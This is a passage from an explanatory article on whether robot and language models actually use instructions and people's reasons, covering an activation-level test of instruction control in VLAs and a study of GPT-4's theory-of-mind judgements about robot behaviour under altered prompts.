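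A robot may also represent an instruction without following it. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes a test for this in VLAs. At chosen moments, the researchers change only the instruction, keeping the camera images, the robot's state and the random noise fixed. They then use the policy's own output stage to read, layer by layer, which movement the policy is heading towards. If "pick up the mug" and "pick up the bowl" lead to the same movement when both objects are there, the instruction isn't controlling the movement, even if a probe could find it in the activations.

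### The reason: what somebody else has in mind

The key in the grid was a step towards the model's own goal, but a parent's reason is about what another person wants. To use that reason well, the robot may also need to work out what that person knows or can see, an ability psychologists call theory of mind.

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested a related skill by asking GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 how a person watching a robot would see its behaviour. In one situation, the robot has to take a block to a place on its left or a place on its right. It picks up the block and takes one step left, and the models are asked whether the observer could tell where it is going.

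There were 20 such situations, and 100 people answered the same questions, 20 in each of five settings. GPT-4 did well at first, and a statistical test found no significant difference between its answers and people's. Then the researchers changed the prompts:

- They added an irrelevant detail, such as a label on the robot reading "Not a Legible Agent" that the observer can't read. GPT-4's accuracy fell for all four kinds of behaviour tested.
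- They added that the observer can't see the robot, which makes "Can't say" the correct answer. GPT-4 got 1 of the 20 situations right.
- They asked the same question ten times. GPT-4 kept switching between yes and no.

The last result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers had set the model's randomness to its maximum. The second is more serious because what the observer can see is central to the question. The human comparison for the changed prompts is limited to one situation, shown on video to 20 people. When the researchers blurred the video so that people couldn't see the robot, 75% correctly chose "Can't say". GPT-4 with vision also reported that it couldn't see the robot, but still got the question wrong.

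Both models are now three years old. Newer models may do better on the 20 situations, since the tests with scrambled names showed that they are much less sensitive to surface changes in planning problems, but someone would have to run the situations again to find out. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can predict what an observer would think, not that it uses a person's reason when it writes a program.

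None of the experiments described here that looked inside models gave the model a person's reason for a goal. Researchers could start with the paired kitchens, training a probe to tell the two opposite reasons apart before the model writes any code. They could then edit the activations from one case to resemble those from the other. If the model uses the reason, the edit should change which shelf its program chooses and leave the rest of the code the same.

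The probe would also need a control, because it might detect only the word "cannot". The test prompts should therefore give the same reason in very different words, such as "she grabs everything she can get hold of", and include sentences that contain "cannot" but have nothing to do with the toddler's reach.
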